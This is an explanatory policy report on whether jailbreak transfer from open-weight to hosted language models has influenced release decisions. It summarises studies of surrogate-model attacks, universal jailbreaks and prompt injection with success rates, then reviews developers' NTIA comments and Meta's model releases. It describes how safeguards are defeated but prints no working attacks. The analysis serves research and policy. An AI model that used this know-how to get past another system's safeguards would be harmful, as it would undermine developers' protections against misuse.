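# Whether jailbreak transfer to closed models has shaped any model-release decision

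## What would it mean for jailbreak transfer to shape a release decision?

Companies release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two main ways. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. With a hosted (or closed) model, the company keeps the weights private and offers the model only through a website or a programming interface. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are open-weight models, and Anthropic's Claude models are hosted. OpenAI and Google release both kinds. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are open-weight, while OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are hosted. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training data and pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier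 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

Both kinds of model usually come with safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add protections around it, such as filters and account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. A jailbreak developed on one model sometimes works on another, which is called transfer. An open-weight model used in place of a hosted one to search for jailbreaks is called a surrogate. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the danger that a malicious user can prepare an attack on a model they have downloaded, then immediately use it on one they haven't downloaded.

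Transfer therefore gives a developer a possible reason for caution about publishing a model's weights: they might help someone attack a different model, perhaps another company's. This risk is separate from what the open-weight model can do by itself. Has any developer acted on that reason, or considered it and set it aside? The evidence is in release documents, public statements and comments to regulators. Interpreting it requires knowing how strong transfer is and what a document must contain to count as evidence.

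### Transfer from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that inputs they had found on small open-weight models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. The success rate was up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and only 2.1% on Claude. They had shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. Later that year a policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, stated the implication for release decisions: "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others".

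In tests from 2025 and 2026, jailbreaks transferred weakly to the leading hosted models in some cases and substantially in others. Transfer tends to be stronger when the source and target models are alike.

The 2023 technique itself hardly transfers any more. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), prompts that the technique produced on a small Qwen model worked on OpenAI's o4-mini 2.0% of the time and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.7% of the time. The paper's own, newer method reached 64.0% and 71.3%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks that had received the top harm score on gpt-oss-120b and replayed them unchanged on other models. Twenty-eight drew seriously harmful answers from GPT-5 and 28 from Gemini 3 Flash, compared with seven from Claude Opus 4.7 and six from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only seven of GPT-5's 28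 harmful answers received the top harm score.

Attacks that use images have had more trouble transferring. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier image attacks as fitting a single surrogate model so closely that they fail on others, a problem its own method aims to fix. Some attacks also transfer poorly in prompt injection, a close relative of jailbreaking in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a model reads while working for someone else. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tuned attacks on a small Qwen model and then tried them on other models. The attacks worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but roughly 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models.

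That gap fits what Angell and colleagues found across 380 pairs of open-weight models, where no pair of closely similar models showed weak transfer. Zou and colleagues had already suspected that similarity helps attacks transfer, because one of their surrogates had been trained on ChatGPT's output. But similarity doesn't guarantee transfer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks replayed between generations of Google's Gemma drew harmful help only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, against 12.3% to 33.7% on the generation each attack was developed for. The replayed attacks avoided a refusal far more often, up to 52% of the time, and an earlier version of the paper reported those higher rates as its transfer figures. So a published transfer rate may measure how often a model gave dangerous help, or only how often it did not refuse.

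Transfer also depends on which model an attack was first used against. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public contest with 464 participants and 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13, worked on the other models at rates of 44% to 81%. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which attacks also transferred better from some source models than from others, and it treats the high overall transfer as a warning of correlated failures. If the pattern in the later contest is general, a poorly defended open-weight model is a poor surrogate for a well-defended hosted one, and a developer who strengthens an open-weight model's refusals would make it a more useful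 practice target.

### From published weights to harm

A high transfer rate would not by itself justify withholding a model. A developer that held back weights on this ground would be relying on a chain of five events:

1. The developer publishes the weights.
2. An attacker studies them and finds a jailbreak.
3. The jailbreak also works on a hosted model.
4. The hosted model's other safeguards fail to stop the attacker.
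5. Harm follows that would not have happened otherwise.

The condition attached to the harm is known as marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents it as one way to assess open-weight models, but cautions that small increases can add up over time. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat, establishes the existing risk and the existing defences without open models, shows what open models add, asks how easily new defences could answer it, and states the assumptions. An argument from jailbreak transfer has to pass the same steps. They applied the test to seven earlier analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six incomplete.

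Publishing a model's weights is the simplest step and the only irreversible one. A company can release a private model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has published, which is why Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional. When deciding whether to publish, a company therefore has to allow for attacks that nobody has found yet.

It is less clear whether an attacker needs the weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) bases its concern on the premise that no method can generate universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request, for large frontier models without access to their weights. Attackers would then have to prepare these jailbreaks on open models and transfer them. That premise now looks weaker, because *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports numerous universal jailbreaks for two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini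 3.1 Pro. Hofer and colleagues also had more success against GPT-5 when they attacked it directly, with a different method. About 4.5% of those attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 1% of the attempts that came from a surrogate. Using a surrogate still has the advantage of privacy, because the developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious accounts but cannot see someone practising on a downloaded copy of another model.

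Even if the jailbreak transfers, the hosted model's developer may have filters in place and, as Kapoor and colleagues note, can in theory restrict or block access, which a publisher of weights cannot. They also warn against assuming that such defences work. Companies' models differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks, so a transferred jailbreak might succeed against one company's product and fail against another's. The same search that found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every frontier model could still be jailbroken, although for some models the time this took had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

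Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, which bears on whether the harm would have happened without transfer. Someone who holds the weights can strip out the safeguards and misuse the open-weight model itself, so transfer adds harm mainly where the closed model can do something for the attacker that the open one cannot. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that how much risk open-weight models add in general is unsettled.

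### What counts as evidence

A developer might hold back open weights to protect hosted models from transferred jailbreaks, whether those models are its own or a rival's. The incentives differ because a company that sells a hosted model built much like its open-weight one would itself be harmed by a transferred attack, whereas damage to a competitor's product falls on the competitor. The damage may not be limited to the developer's own models. In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks found on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's own GPT-5.

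Alternatively, a developer might change a hosted model's release because attackers can already use open-weight models as surrogates. It could add a filter, limit access to vetted customers, or delay the release until attacks prepared on those surrogates no longer work on the hosted model. This decision concerns how and when to release the hosted model, not whether to publish weights.

On either route, the developer must have withheld a model, delayed it or altered its release. Altering includes changing a staged release, in which a developer gives access in steps, by model size, user group or channel, with a review between steps. Transfer is "cited" if the developer gives it as a reason in the documents around the decision, "dismissed" if the developer raises it there but rejects it as a reason, and "not mentioned" if it does not appear in them.

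The framework by Tse and colleagues is a useful example of "not mentioned" because its contributors include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, as well as the safety organisation Concordia AI. Its list of misuse risks covers developers' loss of visibility, lower barriers for well-resourced attackers, the removal of safeguards and the absence of reliable labels on AI-generated content. It does not include attacks that transfer to hosted models. The closest item, on accidents, covers flaws that spread from a few open base models to the many applications built on them, which do not include a rival's hosted model.

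One research team's decision about what to publish clearly depended on transfer. After their contest, Dziemian and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had 8,648 successful attacks. They published 95 of them, all against Qwen, and none of these had transferred to a closed model. They gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes for AI security, and gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. But the team was releasing attack data, so this case isn't evidence about whether transfer has held back a model.

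Jailbreaks of the released model itself do not count either. Developers often test for these, and a bad result could delay a release, but the concern is misuse of that model rather than attacks on a second one. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its two open-weight models were about as robust to known jailbreaks as its hosted o4-mini. That comparison measures how well each model resists jailbreaks, but a test of transfer would measure whether a jailbreak found on gpt-oss also works on o4-mini. Malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own open-weight model further before release to measure the worst an abuser could make of it, does not count for the same reason. Warnings from outsiders, such as the one in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, prove only that the argument was available to developers from 2023 on.

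Even if a developer cites transfer as a reason for its decision, it need not be the real cause. Keeping weights private also keeps customers paying for access, and safety is a more attractive explanation than revenue. A developer that dismisses transfer may have commercial reasons too, since *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists economic, strategic and reputational benefits for a company that publishes weights. Risk is also not meant to settle the decision alone, and Kapoor and colleagues say their own test offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or the downsides of not releasing. A citation deserves more weight if the developer made it before the decision, named the hosted models it had in mind, and changed something that transfer would explain and other risks would not, such as training the open-weight model to differ from the hosted one. A company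 whose documents never mention transfer may still have discussed it in private.

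## What did developers tell regulators about the risks of open weights?

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful AI models whose weights anyone can obtain. The order called them "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or that someone could easily modify to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, handled the consultation. In February 2024 it issued a request for comment for a report on the models' risks and benefits and on suitable policy.

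When NTIA announced the request, its administrator, Alan Davidson, said that the accessibility that makes open-weight models useful also poses serious risks. The request had nine questions, most of them in several parts. NTIA asked how the risks of publishing weights compare with the risks of keeping them private, and, in a follow-up, whether governments or other actors could use published weights in novel ways to create security risks. It also asked about safeguards and how publishing weights could make AI safer. None of the questions mentioned jailbreaks or attacks on other models, but respondents could have discussed transfer in answering the one about novel security risks.

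NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments, but the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362. Several AI companies dated theirs 27 March 2024, eight months after Zou and colleagues published their transfer results. OpenAI, Google and Meta had received preliminary findings before publication. If these companies left transfer out of their comments, it was therefore probably not because they were unaware of it.

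In comments to regulators, companies explain which risks they think a release decision should take into account, so the comments are useful evidence even though they are not release decisions. But companies also write them to influence regulation, and may leave out a risk they take seriously, especially if mentioning it would support rules they oppose.

### Losing control of published weights

OpenAI (2024) argued that there is a place for both open-weight and hosted releases, citing its own history with each, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It named two considerations specific to open weights. The first is that other people can modify the model, and some may do so to make it more dangerous, so a developer should test what the model can do after the kinds of modification a malicious person could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. The second is that someone who has the weights can often remove safeguards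 placed around the model, so a developer may be unable to rely on those safeguards. OpenAI thought this second consideration had limited consequences at the time because it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky.

Both considerations are about misuse of the open-weight model itself. The comment does not mention jailbreaks of either open-weight or hosted models. The way OpenAI assessed risk may have made transfer easy to overlook. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for catastrophic risks, it rated each model on its capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, persuasion and help with biological or nuclear weapons. A small model with modest abilities would score low even if jailbreaks developed on it transferred very well to GPT-4.

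OpenAI came closest to discussing jailbreak transfer when it explained why it hosts its main models. Together with Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said that if it had published those models' weights, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who develops a jailbreak on another developer's open-weight model and uses GPT-4 only when the jailbreak is ready. OpenAI did not extend its argument to that case, and in making it discussed only its own weights.

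OpenAI also suggested that if a future model would pose severe risks once released, the rest of society would have to become more resilient first. The model's developers could, for example, warn the operators of critical infrastructure or give them early access, so that they could strengthen their defences. OpenAI compared this to how security researchers delay publishing a software flaw until the software's maker has had time to fix it. A similar arrangement would suit jailbreak transfer well, though OpenAI did not propose one. A company about to publish weights could first show the model to the developers of hosted models, who could look for jailbreaks that also work on their own models and train against them.

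Google was in a different position from most of the other companies, because it already had both a leading hosted model, Gemini, and a new open-weight family, Gemma. A jailbreak that transferred from Gemma to Gemini would have damaged Google's own product. In Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), the company listed six reasons why a model is riskier when its weights are public:

- Once the weights are out, it is difficult or impossible to withdraw access to them.
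- Bad actors can fine-tune the model for malicious purposes, whatever its licence prohibits.
- Someone can tamper with an open project, for instance by hiding malicious code in a model, and flaws in an open model can pass to the models that others build from it.
- Developers find it harder to apply central measures, such as filters on a model's output.
- Some abilities may emerge only after wide release, so an early judgement that the marginal risk is low may prove wrong.
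- Many separate releases can add up to a larger risk for society, for instance when people link several open-weight models together.

The list does not include jailbreak transfer to hosted models. The closest item, on tampering, describes flaws that spread from an open-weight model to its own fine-tuned descendants. Google contrasted these models with closed ones, whose known vulnerabilities are easier to identify and patch. It did not consider that an open-weight model might help someone find an unknown vulnerability in a closed one.

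Google's footnotes mentioned both the research on jailbreak transfer and the weakness of closed models, but Google never connected the two as a reason for care in publishing weights. It cited the 2023 transfer paper by Zou and colleagues as an example of safety research that open models had made possible. In another footnote, it acknowledged that bad actors can jailbreak closed models too, citing a study of criminal services built on language models, and added that an open model brings the further risk of malicious modification.

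Google was the most cautious of the large developers on release decisions. It said it had held Gemma to a higher standard than its proprietary models because fewer protections are available once weights are public. Its staff had fine-tuned a base model to bring out undesirable behaviour as strongly as possible, then measured how close it came to dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. The results raised no concerns. But Google foresaw a strong presumption against publishing the weights of some future models, particularly any that could speed up the development of hacking tools. Like OpenAI's ratings, these tests and this presumption concern a model's capabilities.

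Google also suggested a procedure for the most capable models. A developer considering publishing the weights would first offer the model through a controlled channel, such as a programming interface, for an extended period without major safety incidents. This kind of staged release makes sense as a precaution against unexpected problems with the model itself, but it would do little about jailbreak transfer. If the developer kept selling the hosted version after publishing the weights, attackers could practise on an exact copy, and only the filters and monitoring around the hosted version would still protect it. If Google had been thinking about transfer, it would probably have added a condition about how long the two versions may overlap.

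Microsoft (2024) also raised loss of control. A table in its comment sets out the risks of each way of distributing a model. According to the table, a developer cannot monitor or prevent downstream misuse when the weights are public, but shares responsibility with the customer when the model is hosted. The table has columns only for risks to the model's developer and risks to the people and companies that use the model, so it has no place for a risk to another company's hosted model.

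Microsoft recommended phased releases when wide distribution makes a risk worse, so that a developer can measure and respond to unexpected problems on a smaller scale before releasing weights it cannot take back. It also recommended judging marginal risk. It argued that if a model is no more dangerous than information already on the internet, how widely the model spreads may not matter much. That holds for information a person could look up, but a jailbreak for a hosted model is different, since it may not exist until someone studies the released weights.

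### Arguments that closed models are no safer

The companies that argued hardest for open weights cited jailbreaks of hosted models as evidence for their own side. Meta told NTIA that closed models "create an illusion of security", though in that passage it was talking mainly about theft and leaks. It argued that if someone stole a closed model's weights, or the developer released them by accident, only the developer would know enough about the model to limit the harm. Meta concluded that regulators should focus on responsible deployment, whether or not companies publish the weights.

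Meta raised jailbreaks in its discussion of marginal risk. Following Kapoor and colleagues, it compared open models first with older technology and then with closed models. It wrote that a closed approach is not necessarily safer, because weights can leak, insiders can be a threat and "API safeguards are fallible", meaning that the protections on a model accessed through a programming interface can fail. The footnote cites the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues.

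The paper does support that statement. But its jailbreaks came from open-weight models, so the same experiment is also evidence that open weights can help people defeat the safeguards of closed models. Meta left that part out. Its method made the omission easy, because Meta compared open and closed models to see which was worse, as if an attacker would use only one of them. That comparison leaves out an attacker who uses an open model to prepare an attack on a closed one.

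Meta also answered NTIA's question about new ways to create security risks with published weights. It said that malicious actors will use any technology that serves their aims and are likely to use both open and closed models. It did not mention the possibility of using one kind of model to attack the other.

Elsewhere in the comment, Meta described the discovery of flaws as a benefit of openness. After outsiders found ways to trick its chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, Meta made the chatbot's successor more resistant. Meta also cited *ArtPrompt*, a 2024 study by Fengqing Jiang and colleagues of jailbreaks written in ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). *ArtPrompt* exposed weaknesses in both open and closed models, and Meta expected it to help developers find solutions. Meta argued that a bad actor who finds a flaw in a closed model, by contrast, is unlikely to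 report it, so the model's owner has to discover it alone.

Meta partly conceded a weak point in this argument. The developer of an open-weight model cannot issue patches as a software company does, so a fix goes into the next model while the old copies stay in circulation. Transfer makes this problem worse. When a flaw in Llama also affects a hosted model, another company has to fix the hosted one, and attackers can keep studying the old Llama weights in the meantime. Meta said it had held back some of its own models, but it did not connect any of those decisions with jailbreaks.

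Meta cited *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the policy paper that had warned about transfer in 2023, but for a different point, that safety researchers often lack sufficient access to advanced models.

Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used website for sharing open-weight models, came closer than anyone else to saying outright that attacks transfer from open to closed models. When NTIA asked how publishing weights could improve safety, the company wrote that open-weight models help researchers identify attacks before anyone can use them on a large scale. It gave two examples. Researchers had used Meta's Llama 2 to develop a technique for "stealing" the last layer of a proprietary language model. Research had also found that some adversarial attacks "apply to open and closed models", for which Hugging Face cited Zou and colleagues. The company concluded that people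 need to understand the limits of safety techniques.

There is a good case for this view, because a company that learns of a shared weakness from researchers, as several did in 2023, can start work on it before criminals find it. But criminals can download the same weights. Whether publishing them helps or harms the hosted model depends on who finds the weakness first, how quickly the hosted model's developer can respond, and whether attackers would have found it anyway by probing the hosted model directly. Hugging Face did not address any of these questions.

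It cited the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues again in its answer about security risks. There it said that open-weight models can pose greater risks than hosted ones only when three conditions hold: the misuse requires fine-tuning that the hosted service does not offer, an automatic system can easily recognise malicious content, and the hosted model's safeguards withstand basic evasion such as jailbreaking. The paper provides evidence on the third condition. Under this test, the more easily jailbreaks transfer from open-weight models to hosted ones, the weaker the hosted safeguards look and the smaller the extra risk of open weights appears. Transfer would therefore count in favour of publishing weights, even where the published weights made the attack possible.

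GitHub (2024), the software-sharing site that Microsoft owns, divided risks into malicious use and reckless use. It counted weaknesses that outsiders exploit, including prompt injection, as reckless use. It argued that open weights add no risk in this category, because a person who relies on a vulnerable model is exposed whether its weights are public or private. This is true of any single model, but GitHub overlooked the possibility that one model's public weights make another model's weaknesses easier to find.

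GitHub accepted that open weights add some risk of malicious use, since people can build applications on them without the filters and monitoring common in hosted services. But it judged that the evidence did not justify government restrictions. For fundamentally new types of models, it suggested that developers consider a staged release before publishing the weights. It also warned against "security through obscurity", which means trying to protect a system by hiding how it works. GitHub's comment does not mention transfer, and it does not apply this warning to withholding weights to protect hosted models. Someone could extend it that way by arguing that the hosted model's flaws exist either way and that withholding the weights only postpones their discovery.

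Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, also said that access to the weights helps people find vulnerabilities. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it argued that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood" of an open model, while managing the risks of a closed one may depend on trusting its developer.

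### What NTIA wrote itself

In its July 2024 report, NTIA described transfer as a risk. In the "Public Safety" section, which covers dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, the agency acknowledged that experiments on published weights often help researchers defend against new attacks, but added that they can also "illuminate new channels for malicious actors to exploit proprietary models". It reasoned that open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones, and gave the example of a jailbreak discovered on Llama 2 that also works on GPT-4 and Claude.

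NTIA returned to the idea when it discussed cyberattacks, which it said could include using open models to exploit vulnerabilities in other AI models through prompt injection, data extraction or the poisoning of training data. It did not estimate the size of the danger, and it described the marginal cybersecurity risk of open weights as unclear. Its example seems to refer to the work of Zou and colleagues. If so, it needs some qualification, because those jailbreaks seldom worked on Claude.

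NTIA took the Llama 2 example from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper that Meta had cited for another purpose. For some other points in this section, NTIA cited comments it had received, including one from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but it cited no developer on transfer. Officials had read much the same literature as the companies. They gave a sentence or two to transfer as a risk, while the companies treated the underlying research as a point in favour of openness or did not mention it.

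The omission is more informative in some comments than in others. Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub were arguing against restrictions, so they had little reason to volunteer another risk of open weights. OpenAI and Google had hosted models to protect, and both were willing to name risks of publishing weights. Google even suggested that developers should not publish some future models. If either company had regarded transfer as a strong reason to withhold weights, its comment would have been a natural place to say so. But that would have meant telling a regulator that outsiders could use another developer's model to jailbreak GPT-4 or Gemini.

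| Developer | Document | Transfer as a reason for caution | Use of the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Comment to NTIA, March 2024 | Not mentioned | Not cited |
| Google | Comment to NTIA, March 2024 | Not mentioned | Cited as research that open models made possible |
| Meta | Comment to NTIA, 2024 | Not mentioned | Cited as evidence that hosted safeguards can fail |
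| Microsoft | Table of risks in its comment to NTIA, March 2024 | Not mentioned | Not cited |
| GitHub | Comment to NTIA, March 2024 | Not mentioned | Not cited |
| Hugging Face | Comment to NTIA, 2024 | Not mentioned as a risk; raised as an argument for open weights | Cited twice, on shared attacks and on weak hosted safeguards |

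## Did Meta, Google or Mistral hold back or change an open-weight release because of it?

Meta has withheld several models, delayed one, and put another through extra safety training before publishing its weights. The reasons it gave for particular decisions include unfinished testing, voice impersonation and an unexplained mention of security, but not jailbreak transfer. Google published its first Gemma models after tests that it called stricter than those for its hosted models. In its launch post, it did not consider whether a jailbreak found on Gemma might also work on Gemini.

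### Models Meta held back in the Llama years

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month that Zou and colleagues reported that jailbreaks transfer. It had trained models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, but it delayed releasing the 34-billion-parameter one. Meta explained in a footnote to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) that the delay was due to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red-teaming a model means deliberately attacking it to find its failures before other people do.

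Meta delayed one size of Llama 2 for a documented safety reason, but the cause was a shortage of time rather than an alarming test result. Concern about jailbreak transfer is a poor explanation for the delay, because anyone who wanted to use Llama 2 as a surrogate could develop attacks on the three sizes Meta did publish. Those included the largest, so a fourth would have added little.

Before the release, human raters judged how Llama 2's chat versions answered about 2,000 hostile prompts, some of which took several turns of conversation. They also judged other open and closed models, but this comparison did not measure jailbreak transfer.

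It would have been worth testing whether jailbreaks transferred from Llama 2 to a hosted model, because in 2023 GPT-4 could do a good deal for an attacker that Llama 2 could not. Touvron and colleagues reported that the largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0 but far below GPT-4's 86.4. On a programming test, it scored 29.9 against GPT-4's 67.0.

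In its 2024 comment to NTIA, Meta named two more models that it had not opened. One was Audiobox, which generates audio. Meta published a demonstration and a research paper but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model, partly so that they could study safety measures. It was worried that people would use Audiobox itself for voice impersonation and other abuse, which makes this Meta's clearest case of withholding a model over misuse. The other model reconstructs images from a person's brain activity, and Meta gave no reason for withholding it.

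Meta also said that its research models went through a review similar to the ethics review of medical studies, and that it limited the release of weights when researchers could not yet fix a safety problem in the model. It thought that some very advanced models should go to researchers first, to give them time to understand the risks. Even while arguing for openness, Meta left open the option of closing a model for purely commercial reasons. Publishing a model might make no business sense given the cost of training, which by one estimate would exceed $1 billion for the next generation of language models within a few years.

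### Meta's risk thresholds

Meta later set rules for its most capable models in its Frontier AI Framework. In the first version, Meta defined the high and moderate risk thresholds by uplift, meaning how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. It promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Meta released a revised version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems.

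The procedure starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes. For each one, Meta's staff and outside experts describe threat scenarios, or ways the outcome could happen. They then test whether the model, before any safeguards, could contribute substantially to one of those scenarios. If it could, Meta rates the model high or critical and may release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision.

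Meta treats publishing weights as a separate kind of release within this procedure. Staff state early whether they plan to open a model, because the plan affects which tests they run. If a model moves from hosted access to open weights, Meta commits to updating its published safety report. At either point, someone could consider how releasing the weights would affect other companies' models.

None of the eight outcomes on Meta's list involves getting past another model's safeguards, so Meta has little reason to consider jailbreak transfer. The three in cybersecurity are large cyberattacks, the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a very large scale. The second is the closest to jailbreak transfer, since a new jailbreak is also an unknown flaw in a popular product. But it concerns a model skilled enough to find and exploit flaws on its own.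 A surrogate doesn't need that skill, because the attacker does the searching and the surrogate only has to react much as the target would. A model could therefore make a good surrogate and still get a low rating from Meta, as it could from OpenAI.

However, these rules do not exclude transfer. Meta accepts that the route to a catastrophe can involve many things outside the model, and its final decisions can consider factors that the framework does not cover. It also keeps the detailed steps of its threat scenarios private while it works out how much it can safely disclose, and its staff may have considered transfer as one of those steps.

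### Muse Spark, closed in April and open in October

In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, qualified the company's support for openness. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring new safety concerns, including the danger of an AI that sets out to replace large parts of society. According to Fortune (2025), he said Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". These concerns are a reason to open fewer models, but they are too general to explain any particular release decision.

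In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) described it as even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, suggests one possible safety reason for keeping the model hosted. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute materially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated that risk as high. To lower the rating, it used refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent abuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. If Meta published the weights, only the refusals would remain, and only until someone removed them. That would be a good reason to keep a model closed, but it concerns what people could do with Muse Spark itself, not whether jailbreaks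 developed on it would transfer to closed models.

Meta also tested how well Muse Spark resisted jailbreaks and prompt injection, and compared it with three other companies' hosted models. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests, from an attacker that adapts over several turns | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
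| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| FORTRESS, an outside benchmark | 20.3 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 29.8 |
| AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Meta's scorecard doesn't measure how often a jailbreak found on Muse Spark also works on the other three models, but the scores allow a guess. If attacks transfer more easily from well-defended models to weaker ones, as they did in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, a jailbreak that gets Muse Spark to help with a cyberattack would have a good chance of working on GPT-5.4, and a prompt injection that works on Muse Spark would have a poor chance against Claude Opus 4.6. But attackers would hardly need a surrogate to get hacking help from GPT-5.4, since 59% of the attacks on it in Meta's test succeeded anyway. A surrogate would help them most against Claude, where transfer looks least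 likely.

Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on the hardest steps in preparing a chemical or biological attack, a comparison that bears on marginal risk. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, and the best open model scored 53.3. The best open model led on biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack. Results like these could support publishing Muse Spark's weights, but the tests did not measure whether the weights would help someone jailbreak a different model.

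In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that can run on a laptop. It was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, 16 months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Meta trained it by distillation, a process in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The larger model was the hosted Muse Spark.

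Glimmer's release gave Meta a natural occasion to worry about jailbreaks transferring to one of its own products. Glimmer was closely related to Muse Spark, and jailbreaks tend to transfer more easily between related models. It was also much less capable, scoring 35 on Artificial Analysis's index of ability, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, the hosted flagship at the time. An attacker who developed jailbreaks on Glimmer could therefore have gained access to greater capabilities by using them on the hosted model. Meta released Glimmer anyway, under a licence with very few restrictions.

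Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists safety areas that include harmful content, privacy, the model's behaviour as an agent, and the three catastrophic risks in Meta's framework. All of these areas concern Glimmer's own behaviour. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, adds that the evaluation used datasets of hostile prompts.

Meta reopened for political and competitive reasons. Nolan reported that Zuckerberg argued a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg also argued that safety depends on a balance of power and that concentrating AI in a few hands is itself dangerous. Someone who accepts this argument will see withholding weights as a safety risk, and will want strong evidence before withholding them to protect another company's hosted model. According to SiliconANGLE,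 Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's board would be able to define safety criteria for evaluating its releases.

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and is the open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), says the model received additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations". It also says the model met the thresholds that Meta's safety framework requires for release. The post does not mention attacks on other models.

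Meta's decision to give Muse Spark Open extra training looks the most like something a developer worried about transfer might do, since the training makes the open model differ from the hosted one. But Meta said the training was meant to strengthen the model's safeguards, which could make Muse Spark Open more useful for developing jailbreaks against the hosted model. A developer trying to prevent transfer would want to know whether jailbreaks that still work on the open model also work on the hosted one, and would try to make the two vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

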